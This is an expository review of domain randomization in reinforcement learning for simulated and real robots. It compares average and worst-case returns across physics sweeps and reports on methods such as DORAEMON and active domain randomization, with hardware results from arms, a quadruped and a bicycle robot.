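Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) report in *Active Domain Randomization* that a pushing arm lost good behaviour it had learned early in training. They suggest that a random mix of easy and hard physics makes a policy learn and unlearn repeatedly, but they did not isolate the cause of the decline.

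Better evidence for forgetting comes from a different kind of imbalance. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) examines training in which thousands of simulated robots start their episodes together and each update uses only a short piece of every episode. One batch then contains only the beginnings of episodes, the next only slightly later moments, and so on until all the robots restart. In a toy task with a different correct action at each stage, performance got worse as episodes grew longer, and the researchers traced this to the policy forgetting each stage between visits. Starting the simulators at different stages prevented the problem.

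Rare physics produces similar gaps, since with 240 episodes per update, a combination that occurs in one episode in 10,000 appears in only about one update in 42. But these experiments varied the stage of the task, not the physics, so they support the claim of interference between regimes only by analogy.

### Running a million simulators at once

The hopper's 240 episodes per update are few by the standards of training on graphics processors. Such training usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects data from many simulators, takes several gradient steps on it, and limits how much the policy changes before collecting more.

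*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) investigates why PPO often stops improving well below the best possible return. Its experiments included a locomotion task with 512 different robot bodies. When each update changed the policy too much for the amount of noise in the batch, performance levelled off even though the policy kept changing substantially with each update. When the researchers put a tighter limit on how much each update could change the stalled policies, learning resumed at once and performance eventually matched that of runs that had used the tighter limit throughout, so the stalled networks had been capable of a better average return.

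More simulators helped because they made the policy changes smaller and less noisy. In Kinetix, a varied two-dimensional physics environment, training with standard settings stalled before ten billion steps, while training with more than a million parallel simulators kept improving the policy up to a trillion. On a smaller scale, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) held the total number of steps constant in a maze task and generally found better performance with more simulators, even though the policy received fewer updates.

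These are averages, and an average over 512 bodies can rise while the policy still fails on a few of them. For a regime of probability 0.001, increasing the batch from 240 complete episodes per update to a million raises the expected number of rare examples from 0.24 to 1,000 and cuts the noise by a factor of about 65. But the regime still contributes 0.1 percent of the weight, and by the earlier calculation its signal would only just match the noise in a single update. A larger batch also doesn't remove conflicts between regimes or create a gradient where small changes to the policy make no difference.

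Adding simulators also helps less if each one keeps the physics it received at the start, as in the two humanoid projects that draw parameters only once. With 4,096 such simulators, there is about a 66 percent chance that a one-in-10,000 combination of parameters never appears in the run, however long training lasts.

### A test for learning failure

A single comparison can show that a failure was one of learning. If another policy, found by any method, does better than the trained one both under the rare physics and on average, then the trained policy's failure was not a worthwhile tradeoff for higher average return. Both policies must have the same sensors and memory, and the average must be taken over the original training distribution, including all the common physics.

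An experiment with a simulated moon lander comes close to meeting this test. Mehta and colleagues varied the strength of the lander's main engine uniformly between 8 and 20. The policy trained on the whole range failed to solve the task with weak engines, while a policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better with them. Every policy they compared solved the task at strengths above 12. A quarter of the draws fell between 8 and 11, so learning can fail even where data are plentiful.

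Paul and colleagues obtained a starker result with the four-legged ant. At speeds above 2, the ant had a 5 percent chance of damage, which brought a large penalty and ended the episode immediately. Ants trained the ordinary way exceeded that speed about half the time and had a median mean return of −1,669. Ants trained with an adjusted chance of damage scored 674 when tested under the original 5 percent.

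The hopper trained on its worst tenth of episodes does not provide such evidence, because it was steadier than the ordinary one but had a lower mean return. A trade-off would produce this result, but so could a learning failure, since a better policy may exist that nobody has found yet.

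## Failures found by sweeping the physics of simulated walking and running robots

A policy with a high average return can, in theory, fail completely in part of its training range. To check whether training produces such policies, researchers run parameter sweeps, in which they train a policy once, freeze it, and test it under many fixed physics settings.

The four sweeps date from 2016 to 2024 and use simple simulated bodies. They also used little training by current standards. The two most recent studies stopped at five million simulator steps, whereas Beukman and colleagues continued some runs to a trillion. Longer training might remove some of the learning failures.

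### How a parameter sweep works

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) used a typical design in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*. They varied one, two or three physical parameters and tested ten evenly spaced values of each, including both ends of its range, so three parameters gave 1,000 combinations. They ran the robot for 30 episodes under each combination and averaged the returns. Their worst-case return is the lowest of these averages, and their average return is the mean of all of them. They repeated this for ten separately trained policies and reported the mean over the ten.

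A grid like this gives extreme physics more weight than uniform sampling in training would. In a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points, 488 of the 1,000 have at least one parameter at an end of its range. If training draws all three parameters uniformly, only about 30 percent of draws have a parameter within half a grid step of an end. The difference is proportionally larger at the eight corners, where all three parameters are extreme. The corners make up 0.8 percent of the grid, but only 0.14 percent of training draws fall within half a step of them in every parameter.

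Bell-shaped training distributions make extreme physics rarer in training than on an even grid. In the hopper experiment of Rajeswaran and colleagues, the region where all four parameters are in the lowest tenth of their ranges would have a weight of 1 in 10,000 on an even grid, but it receives only about two in a million training draws. A policy that fails on a quarter of the grid may therefore fail on much less than a quarter of its training draws, and its average return over the grid differs somewhat from the average that training maximized.

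Random error also makes the measured worst-case return too low. If a policy were equally good under all 1,000 combinations, the lowest of its 1,000 measured averages would still be about 3.2 standard errors below the true value, because each average has some random error and the lowest is the one with the largest error downward. This effect is small compared with the gaps of several thousand in some of the results below, but it grows with the size of the grid.

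Grids can also miss failures, because a region slightly less than one grid step wide in each of three parameters can lie entirely between the test points. Such a region may contain one training draw in 730. A grid sweep is good at finding failure regions that are large or at the edge of the range, but it can easily overlook a small one in the middle.

### The hopper that fell on a quarter of the grid

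Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the hopper's torso mass between 3 and 9, the ground friction between 1.5 and 2.5, the foot joint's damping between 1 and 4, and the armature (joint inertia) between 0.5 and 1.5. Mass and friction affected performance most.

They trained one policy on the middle values alone and the others on random draws. For a given ε, the first 100 updates used every episode and the last 100 used only the worst fraction ε of each batch, so ε = 1 is ordinary training for the average. They then tested every policy on a grid:

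| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| Random physics, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| Random physics, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| Random physics, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| Random physics, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
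| Random physics, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

Randomization nearly doubled the mean return, but the hopper trained for average return had a 25th percentile of 1,928, well below the roughly 2,500 that corresponds to hopping through a whole episode without falling. So in more than a quarter of the tests, it either fell or hopped very slowly. It probably fell, because in the same experiments mismatched physics made hoppers fall when they tried to move forward. If it earned reward at the same rate as in its median run, it would have fallen after about 560 of 1,000 steps in a run that earned 1,928, and after about 390 in one that earned 1,354.

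The share of the training distribution that these failures cover depends on where they occur in the grid. If they occurred only with the heaviest and lightest torsos, for example, a quarter of the grid would correspond to about 9 percent of the training draws. Such draws would be uncommon but not rare. A run of 48,000 episodes would include more than 4,000 of them, so scarce data alone could not explain the failures.

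Most of these conditions were possible to handle. The hopper trained on its worst tenth of episodes has a 10th percentile of 2,848, so it scored below 2,500 in fewer than a tenth of the tests. Therefore, in at least 15 percent of the grid, this hopper stayed up and the other apparently did not. A simpler experiment, which varied only the torso mass, supports this. Training on the worst tenth of episodes produced a hopper that succeeded almost uniformly at every mass tested from 3 to 9.

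The hopper trained for average return had a median return 175 higher than the hopper trained on its worst tenth, but its 10th-percentile return was 1,494 lower. This looks like a trade-off, unless some undiscovered policy beats both. Training concentrated on mid-range physics, where the first hopper probably had its advantage, so its lead in mean return should be even larger under the training distribution than on the grid.

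The figures are also somewhat noisy. The 25th percentile doesn't rise steadily as ε falls from 1, dropping from 2,187 at ε = 0.75 to 1,969 at ε = 0.5. Differences of a couple of hundred between neighbouring settings may mean little, but the jump in the 10th percentile from 1,354 to 2,848 is much too large to dismiss as noise. Even at ε = 0.1, the 5th percentile is only 1,618, so some failures remained in the hardest conditions.

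### A half-cheetah that did badly on its own training range

In one sweep, randomization lowered the average itself. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained ten half-cheetah policies with the torso mass multiplied by a factor drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 and all friction multiplied by a factor drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.9. They trained ten more on the default body, with no randomization. Each policy trained for about 70 million steps.

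The randomized half-cheetahs averaged 3,864 on the range they had trained on. Those trained on the default body averaged 5,659 on the same range, although it doesn't include the default friction, a factor of 1.

The randomized policies did well when friction was low and much worse over the rest of the range. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that maximizing expected return had improved performance under some physics at the expense of the rest. To check, they trained new half-cheetahs on friction factors from 0.5 to 1.5, and randomization then gave the best average of the methods they compared. This range is wider than the first, so width can't have been the problem. Something about very low friction seems to have led the policies to learn a gait that worked poorly at higher friction.

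They also blamed difficulties in the optimization for part of the result, and this explanation fits the figures better. A procedure that successfully maximized the average would have selected the policy that scored 5,659 over the one that scored 3,864. The averages cover a set of test points rather than random draws, but the weighting probably doesn't explain a difference of 1,795. This meets the test for a learning failure, because training missed a policy that was better even on its own objective. It also missed the policies of half-cheetahs trained on default physics against five adversaries (networks that interfered with the motor commands), which averaged 6,323 on the same range.

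The policy did worse on friction values that made up much of a uniform range, so this is not a failure in a rare regime. It is not clearly catastrophic either, since a half-cheetah with a return of 3,864 is still running forward, only more slowly than it could. The experiment does show that a policy can specialize in part of its training range without any gain in average return.

The same study also found large benefits from randomization. Randomizing mass and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3 raised the hopper's average from 1,182 to 2,662. The ant improved from 6,336 to 6,743 with the same ranges as in the half-cheetah's first experiment.

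Vinitsky and colleagues ran eight further tests on each body, giving some body parts the highest friction in the range and others the lowest. Training had applied a single friction factor to the whole simulation, so these mixtures were outside the training distribution. The randomized ants averaged 3,613, but they scored between 6,120 and 6,150 on four tests and between 700 and 1,390 on the other four. Ants trained by every other method did badly on the same four tests, so the sweep doesn't show whether any policy could have walked well under those conditions.

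Two methods of training the hopper had nearly the same average return on the eight tests but very different lowest scores. The randomized hoppers averaged 1,636 and scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on every test. Hoppers trained against three adversaries averaged 1,598, but scored more than 2,000 on five tests and only about 600 on the other three. A hopper that stood still for a whole episode would earn about 1,000, so a return of 600 almost certainly means a fall.

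### Average and worst-case returns on 12 walking and running tasks

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six simulated bodies. Twelve of the tasks vary the physics of the ant, half-cheetah, hopper or walker (a two-dimensional figure with two legs) over wide ranges. They compared ordinary domain randomization, which drew the physics parameters uniformly, with M2TD3, an algorithm that keeps searching for the physics where the current policy does worst and trains it there. The policies from both methods had the same inputs and network size.

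The comparison is useful mainly because a second policy with a better worst case proves that the first policy's failure was avoidable. Each task in the table varies the parameter named in its row and those in the rows above it for the same body.

| Task | Parameter added | Randomized: average | Randomized: worst case | Worst-case training: average | Worst-case training: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
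| Ant 1 | Torso mass | 5,250 | 3,510 | 4,510 | 3,840 |
| Ant 2 | Front left leg mass | 6,320 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 4,130 |
| Ant 3 | Front right leg mass | 3,620 | −320 | 2,660 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | Friction | 5,930 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 3,140 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | Torso mass | 5,790 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 2,610 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | Back thigh mass | 5,540 | 1,090 | 3,790 | 930 |
| Hopper 1 | Friction | 2,570 | 528 | 2,680 | 621 |
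| Hopper 2 | Torso mass | 1,890 | 468 | 2,510 | 533 |
| Hopper 3 | Thigh mass | 1,500 | 210 | 850 | 284 |
| Walker 1 | Friction | 3,590 | 2,190 | 3,700 | 2,830 |
| Walker 2 | Torso mass | 4,540 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 3,140 |
| Walker 3 | Thigh mass | 4,480 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 1,940 |

When one parameter varied, the randomized policies' worst score was 21 to 67 percent of their average. When three varied, it was at most 29 percent, and for the ant it was negative. Part of this decline comes from taking the lowest of 1,000 scores instead of the lowest of ten, but the larger grids also contain harder combinations, such as an ant with a heavy torso and one heavy leg.

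Ant 2 has the clearest gap. Under its worst physics, the randomized ant earned about a quarter of its average return. Worst-case training raised the worst return by 2,490 and lowered the average by 880, which is consistent with a trade-off. Still, the randomized ant's poor result was not inevitable, since the ant trained for the worst case had the same inputs and earned much more than that worst return at every point on the grid.

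A third set of ants, trained only on default physics, averaged 2,280 on the Ant 2 grid, with a worst case of 1,590. Randomization almost tripled the average, to 6,320, but raised the worst case by only 50, which is less than the measurement uncertainty.

On HalfCheetah 1, randomization raised both the average, from 2,790 to 5,930, and the worst case, from −340 to 3,190. Worst-case training reached almost the same worst case, 3,140, but its average was about 2,000 lower than with randomization. During worst-case training, the friction value with the lowest return kept changing among roughly 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. The default is 0.4, so the hardest physics at a given moment could be close to normal as well as at the ends of the range.

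Randomizing friction and torso mass lowered the half-cheetah's average return in one study and more than doubled it in the other. The studies used different training algorithms and different ranges. Tanabe and colleagues went down to a quarter of the default friction, and Vinitsky and colleagues to a tenth. So the earlier learning failure doesn't always occur when the half-cheetah's friction is randomized.

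### When a hopper has too much grip

The Hopper 1 policy had an average return of 2,570 and a worst case of 528, which is too low for a hopper that stayed up. Friction in this task ranged from 0.1 to 3.0, with a default of 1.0. A companion task suggests that the failure came from high friction rather than a slippery floor. When Tanabe and colleagues limited friction to between 0.1 and 2.0, the randomized hopper's worst case was 3,420 and its average was 3,440, so it coped with the slipperiest floor in either task almost as well as with any other.

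Hoppers trained only at the default friction behaved similarly. Their worst case was 2,840 on the narrower range and 400 on the wider one. The two tests differed only in that the wider range included friction above 2.0, so these policies, at least, must fail there. A foot that grips when the gait relies on it sliding could plausibly trip the robot, though the experiment did not examine the cause.

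About a third of the draws in the wider range have friction above 2.0, so the region that contains the failure is not rare, although the failure may occupy only a small part of it. The two tasks also show that worst-case return depends strongly on the chosen limits, since extending one range from 2.0 to 3.0 lowered it from 3,420 to 528.

The variation between training runs suggests that even this failure was avoidable. The worst case of 528 is a mean over ten runs with a standard error of 255, or a standard deviation of about 800. Because hopper returns are practically never negative, that mean and spread are possible only if at least one run of ordinary domain randomization had a worst-case return above 1,600, more than three times the mean. The published averages don't show whether that run also had a better mean return, so they don't establish that the other runs' failure was a learning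 failure.

On Hopper 2, which adds torso mass, randomized training did not produce the best available policy even for its own objective, average return. The policy from worst-case training had an average return 620 higher. Its worst case was also slightly better, 533 against 468, but both policies fell in their worst cases.

### A cart that dropped only the lightest pole

The clearest example of a catastrophic failure inside the training range comes from a task without a legged robot, in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving back and forth. A perfect episode returns 1,000. Tanabe and colleagues varied the pole's mass between 1 and 31, with a default of 4.9, and tested ten evenly spaced masses.

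The randomized policies had an average return of 932 out of 1000 across ten pole masses, with a worst case of 318. The ten tests together fell 680 short of the maximum, and the worst test alone fell 682 short, which is the same within rounding. The policies must therefore have balanced the pole almost perfectly at nine masses and dropped it early at the tenth.

The researchers report that the poor results occurred with light poles. The lightest pole tested had a mass of 1 and the next lightest 4.33, so the failures cover at most about 11 percent of the training draws and may cover far less. A light pole may fall faster than a controller tuned to heavier poles allows for, or it may respond more sharply to the same push, but the sweep does not identify the mechanism.

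The failure here almost certainly came from learning, because another policy with the same inputs had both a better average and a better worst case than the randomized policy. It was trained with a version of worst-case training that kept track of ten candidate masses, and it had an average of 989 and a worst case of 907. The grid exaggerates the difference between the averages because the lightest pole makes up a tenth of it. But the worst-case-trained policy would still have the higher mean under uniform draws unless the randomized policy's failures occupied less than about half a percent of the range.

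When the mass of the cart also varied, the randomized policies averaged 918 over 100 combinations, with a worst case of 57. Their scores therefore fell short of the maximum by a combined 8,200. Each test can fall short by at most 1,000, so the policies must have dropped the pole early in at least eight combinations, which is hard to tell from an average above 900.

### The hardest sweeps repeated

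One research group's results may depend on its software or training settings. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check with *RRLS*, a benchmark suite that includes the same three-parameter ranges for the ant, half-cheetah, hopper and walker. They used a separate implementation of the underlying learning algorithm, trained ten policies per method for five million steps each, and tested them on an evenly spaced grid.

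| Randomized policy | Average, Tanabe and colleagues | Average, Zouitine and colleagues | Worst case, Tanabe and colleagues | Worst case, Zouitine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,620 | 7,501 | −320 | 20 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,540 | 6,170 | 1,090 | 2,211 |
| Hopper | 1,500 | 1,688 | 210 | 245 |
| Walker | 4,480 | 4,611 | 1,320 | 1,318 |

The hopper and walker results agree closely. The half-cheetah's worst case doubled, but it was still little more than a third of the average. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah is naturally well balanced even when its mass or friction changes, which would explain why training for the worst case helps it so little.

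The most revealing case is the ant, whose average return was twice as high in the second study as in the first, while its worst-case return was still close to zero. Ants trained only on default physics averaged 2,600, with a worst case of −124. Randomization raised the average by about 4,900 but the worst case by only about 140, which is less than the several hundred by which the worst case varied between training runs. The pattern is the same as for Ant 2, though the second study used different software and varied one more parameter.

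The ranges for the ant are far wider than manufacturing tolerances would produce. A front leg has a default mass of 0.04 but can have a mass of up to 3.0, or 75 times as much, and the torso can reach nine times its default mass. Results from Zouitine and colleagues suggest that a policy can still make the ant walk across these ranges. In their tests, worst-case training gave the ant a worst-case return of 2,323, so at least one policy earned that much or more under every combination on the grid.

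That policy's average return was 5,577, about 1,900 lower than the randomized ant's. The randomized ant's near-zero return was therefore avoidable, but the only known way to avoid it greatly reduced average return, which is consistent with a trade-off failure.

The cause of the hopper's failures is still unknown. Under the hardest physics, worst-case training scored only 274, against 245 for domain randomization, and the hopper fell in both cases. Some combinations of friction, torso mass and thigh mass in this range may make hopping impossible, or all the methods may have missed a gait that would have worked. A sweep of finished policies cannot show which explanation is right.

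## Failures in manipulation and on real robots

Unlike a walking robot, a robot arm doesn't fall over, and if it pushes an object to the wrong place, it can often push it back. The failure becomes catastrophic when the object slides out of reach or the arm sinks into a pose it can't leave.

### How physics breaks a push or a reach

Once a box leaves the gripper at speed v, it slides a distance v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At half a metre per second, it stops after about 2.5 centimetres if μ is 0.5, 13 centimetres if μ is 0.1, and 42 centimetres if μ is 0.03. A policy that taps the box toward its target on a rough table would overshoot badly on a smooth one.

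A box with an off-centre mass turns as it moves forward if the line of the push passes to one side of its centre of mass. The robot can prevent this by pushing nearer the heavy side, but it can't tell from a camera image which side that is.

Weak motors can make a task impossible from some poses. Holding a 1-kilogram load 30 centimetres from a joint takes about 3 newton-metres of torque. If the motor supplies at most 2.5, the load sinks whatever the policy commands. The policy can still succeed if it avoids such poses, but it must do so before the arm starts to sink.

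### An arm too weak to lift itself

Mehta and colleagues tested two simulated arms. The first, with three joints, had to push a puck to a target while the puck's friction and damping each varied between 0.67 and 1 times the default. The puck stops as soon as the arm stops pushing at the default values, but it keeps sliding when both values are low, as they were in about a quarter of the training conditions. The hard test used even lower values, 0.5 to 0.67 times the default.

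*Active Domain Randomization* compared uniform draws of the physics with its own method, in which a second learned system chooses the physics. A classifier estimates whether each recorded movement came from the randomized simulator or the default one. The second system receives a higher reward when the classifier can recognize the randomized simulator, so it learns to pick physics that changes the policy's behaviour. As the policy improves under that physics, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from its behaviour in the default simulator, and the second system shifts to other physics. Changed behaviour is only a proxy for failure, however, because a policy that handles a slippery puck well may also move differently.

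Five policies were trained with each method for a million steps each. Each policy was then tested from five random starts, giving 25 trials per measurement. On the hard test, the actively trained policies lost much less of their early gains than the uniformly trained ones.

The uniformly trained arm's decline on the hard test is weaker evidence of forgetting than a similar decline in the sliding quarter of the training range would have been. The hard test lies outside the training range, so it has no weight in the expected-return objective, and a policy can get worse there without lowering its average training return.

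The second arm had four joints and had to touch a target with its tip. Two parameters varied for each joint, eight in all. The maximum torque ranged from 1 to 4 times the default. The other parameter, which the paper calls gain in one place and damping in another, ranged from 0.3 to 2 times the default. The hard test used the default torque and 0.2 times the default for the other parameter. Under these conditions, gravity could pull the tip down to where the motors were too weak to raise it again. Mehta and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure state.

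The second setting was outside the training range, so this was not a failure on a rare draw either. But the torque values show that a training distribution can easily make ordinary physics rare. The simulator's default arm has the lowest torque in the range at every joint. If the draws are uniform and independent, all four torques fall in the lowest tenth of the range only once in 10,000 episodes. A million steps make about 10,000 full-length episodes, so a training run would include about one arm nearly as weak as the default.

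The trapped arm also does not meet the recovery condition in Chen and colleagues' theory, because no action can free it. A policy with memory would have to recognize the weak motors before the arm sank too far. Active randomization gave better and more consistent results on this test, so at least part of the poor performance of policies trained with uniform randomization was avoidable.

Mehta and colleagues then ran the policies on real arms, without further training. They changed the motor torque for the reaching task and the puck's friction for a pushing task. In each condition, they tested five policies per method on 25 random targets each, for a total of 125 trials per method. The actively trained policies did as well as or better than the uniformly trained ones, and their results varied less. This supports the simulated comparison, but the average distances do not measure how often an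 arm became stuck or lost the puck.

### Widening the physics while enough episodes succeed

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, start with a narrow range of physics and widen it as the policy improves. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for a policy π and a training distribution p that solve

maximize H(p) subject to P(success | π, p) ≥ α

Here H(p) = −E_{ξ∼p}[log p(ξ)] is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Within fixed limits, entropy is highest when every physics setting is equally likely. The engineers supply a rule that counts each episode as a success or a failure and choose the required success rate α.

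After each batch of episodes, the method updates the policy in the usual way. It then looks for a nearby distribution with higher entropy under which the estimated success rate is still at least α. It estimates this rate by reweighting the episodes it already has, which saves computation. If the success rate has dropped below α, it instead moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate.

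The constraint permits a total failure probability of up to 1 − α, wherever in the distribution the failures occur. Tiboni and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main experiments, so a policy could fail in half of its training draws. A policy that always fails in a regime of probability 0.001 can satisfy the constraint even at α = 0.999. The constraint also treats a near miss and a lost object alike.

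The method can meet the constraint at a higher α by training on less of the hard physics, so raising α doesn't necessarily make the policy handle it. On the simulated hopper, Tiboni and colleagues found that α = 0.9 kept the distribution narrower and gave worse results over the full range than α = 0.5. The method also draws each parameter independently, so it can't make a slippery floor under a heavy robot less likely without making slippery floors or heavy robots less likely in general.

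It makes sense to tolerate some failures because no policy can succeed under some physics. In a small example, a cart has to hold its position on a frictionless slope whose angle varies. If its motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, no policy can hold it on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. Policies trained with different values of α all learned to hold the cart on every feasible slope and failed only on slopes that were too steep. However, a success rate alone cannot show that failures occur only under infeasible physics. Tiboni and colleagues chose the success rate partly because catastrophic returns under infeasible physics do not affect the median return, but sufficiently rare catastrophic returns under feasible physics do not affect the median either.

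### Thirty pushes on a real table

Tiboni and colleagues tested the method on hardware by having a seven-joint arm push a box, 10 centimetres on a side, to within 3 centimetres of a target. Training varied 17 parameters: the box's mass, the sideways position of its centre of mass, the surface friction, and the friction and damping of each joint. The policies also received a short history of states and actions.

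Five methods each produced ten policies. One used fixed physics, and another used ordinary randomization with uniform draws over the full range. LSDR adjusts the training distribution to improve the average return over a reference range. AutoDR widens a uniform range when the policy does well at its edges. The simulated tests used 10,000 random draws from the full range, and the real tests used 30 pushes per method.

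| Training | Success in simulation | Average final distance in simulation | Successes on the real arm | Average final distance on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 15.1% | 11.7 cm | 4 of 30 | 8.1 cm |
| Uniform randomization | 0.02% | 21.0 cm | 0 of 30 | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 8.3 cm | 14 of 30 | 7.4 cm |
| AutoDR | 30.5% | 8.3 cm | 8 of 30 | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 3.2 cm | 18 of 30 | 2.7 cm |

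Policies trained with ordinary randomization failed almost everywhere, including on their own training distribution. This was a learning failure, because policies from other methods got the box much closer to the target across the same draws, and the reward depended mainly on that distance.

A likely cause is that easy physics was too rare. High joint friction makes it hard for an untrained arm to move the box and learn which movements earn reward. Tiboni and colleagues let the friction of each joint vary from 0.03 to 3, but started the three adaptive methods near 0.1. When friction is drawn uniformly, all seven joints fall below 0.3 only about once in 20 million episodes. So the uniformly trained policies probably never had an arm that moved freely enough to start learning.

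The policies trained with DORAEMON still failed in a third of the simulated draws. The task may be impossible in some of those draws, but the results don't show how many. The policies also performed worse when the training distribution came close to uniform, so Tiboni and colleagues kept the best policy from earlier in each run.

The average distances from the target show how bad the failures on the real arm were. A successful push ends between 0 and 3 centimetres from the target, so LSDR's 16 failures must have ended 11 to 14 centimetres away on average, and AutoDR's 22 failures about 5 to 6 centimetres away. LSDR had more successes than AutoDR, but its failures were much worse. DORAEMON's 12 failures averaged less than 7 centimetres, so most were probably near misses.

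Tiboni and colleagues changed the physics between real trials by moving steel bolts inside the box to shift its centre of mass and replacing the table top to increase friction. Each policy made one push in each of three setups, including one with a difficult centre of mass and low friction and one with a difficult centre of mass and high friction. However, the published success rates pool the setups. DORAEMON's 18 successes in 30 pushes (60 percent) could mean six out of ten in every setup, or ten, eight and none, which would be a complete failure under one combination of friction and centre of mass.

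In one reported successful run, the arm touched the box lightly, which revealed the shifted centre of mass, and then moved its gripper to compensate. This kind of low-risk test lets a policy avoid a trade-off failure. It works for the box because a light touch does no lasting harm.

### Physics that training left out

Peng and colleagues also tested their puck-pushing policies on a real arm and counted a push as a success if the puck ended within 7 centimetres of the target. They trained further policies with one source of variation removed at a time to find out which parts of the randomization mattered.

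| Variation removed from training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's links | 64% | 22 |
| Friction of the puck | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The samples are small, but the drop of 41 percentage points without friction variation is about 3.5 times its standard error. The drop for link mass is less certain, at about twice its standard error.

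These failures came from training ranges that were too narrow, since a policy trained with one value of puck friction has no experience with any other. The experiment doesn't show how a fully randomized policy performs in the rare parts of its training range.

One result shows that an average over many physics settings can be misleading about a single machine. A policy with no memory, trained without any randomization, succeeded in 51 percent of simulated episodes with random physics but failed all ten trials on the real arm. If each real trial had succeeded independently with probability 0.51, the chance of ten failures would have been less than one in a thousand. The real arm's physics may have been like that of the simulated episodes where the policy failed, or it may have differed in ways the simulator couldn't represent. When Peng and colleagues sent the same target movement to the real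 and simulated arms, the joints followed clearly different paths.

Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed its contact with the table. The fully randomized policy with memory succeeded in 91 percent of these trials, about as often as without the packet. This is good evidence of robustness to one change, but not to rare physics, because training included many slippery pucks. They drew friction on a logarithmic scale, so about 18 percent of training draws were below 0.2.

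### A robot that carried a measured payload

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* describes a way to check whether the range of physics used in training covers the real robot before a new policy runs on it. The researchers recorded ten runs of a safe existing policy on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, then applied several value estimators from the new policy's training to the recordings. The estimators had been trained to agree on physics inside the range and disagree on physics just outside it, so strong disagreement on the recordings suggested that the range didn't cover the real robot.

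The policy trained with between −1 and 1 kilogram of added mass walked stably in simulation, but the estimators disagreed too much, so the researchers didn't deploy it. They widened the mass range to between −3 and 3 kilograms, trained the policy further, and repeated the check until the policy passed. They adjusted the friction range in a similar way. The resulting policy completed every 60-second walking trial on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, including trials with a 3-kilogram payload.

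No robot fell in this experiment, and nobody knows whether the rejected policy would have made one fall. In simulation, the researchers did deploy policies that the check would have rejected. When they varied the mass of a four-legged ant, policies with high disagreement tended to have low returns. As the training range widened, disagreement fell and returns rose. This supports using the check to warn that a training range is too narrow.

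The payload is useful evidence because its weight is known. Three kilograms is not a rare regime, even though it is at the end of the widened range, because under uniform draws about 8 percent of training episodes would have a load within half a kilogram of it. The three floors differed in friction, but the values are unknown.

The check is also less suited to rare regimes inside the range. It tests whether the real data resembles the training data, not whether the policy can handle it. If the estimators agree on a wrong prediction, as they might where they all had few examples, the policy would pass the check but could still fall. The researchers prove only that low disagreement is necessary, not sufficient, for the real physics to be in the training distribution. They also randomize one parameter at a time, which leaves out failures that require a combination of parameter changes.

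### A bicycle robot that landed badly

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed descriptions of failures on real hardware. The team trained a two-wheeled robot to ride through a slalom, jump a 1.2-metre gap from a ramp, land on a staircase and stop upright. They used domain randomization in training and switched it off for the simulated tests, where the policy succeeded in 99 percent of runs. On the real track, it succeeded in eight of ten consecutive runs.

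If the success rate on the real robot had also been 99 percent, the probability of two or more failures in ten runs would have been only about 0.4 percent. So the gap is real, but ten runs can't measure it precisely, and the result is consistent with true success rates from about 44 to 97 percent. The 99 percent figure is for the simulator's nominal physics, not an average over the randomized training distribution.

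Both falls came just after landing. Jenelten and colleagues explain that landing successfully depends mostly on how the robot leaves the ramp, and that its upper body has no joint to correct a large sideways lean. In simulation, the robot usually left the ramp in nearly ideal condition. They trace the falls to the take-off but do not identify which physical parameter made it worse on the real robot.

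Earlier in development, the real robot failed in three ways that had not occurred in simulation. When it accelerated too hard into the turn before the ramp, it tended to slip off the side. When it rode over the ramp too fast, it flew past the staircase and landed on flat ground, and its upper body couldn't absorb the impact. When it was too slow, its rear wheel hit the front edge of the stairs.

The last of these failures came from damage that the simulation didn't model, not from rare physics. In simulation, the policy could hit the stairs and still finish the course, but on the real robot the impacts burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. Training more often on unusual friction or mass would not necessarily have discouraged these impacts, because the simulated robot still would not have broken. Jenelten and colleagues reduced all three problems over several months by adjusting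 both the randomization and the track, so their results don't show how much the randomization alone contributed.

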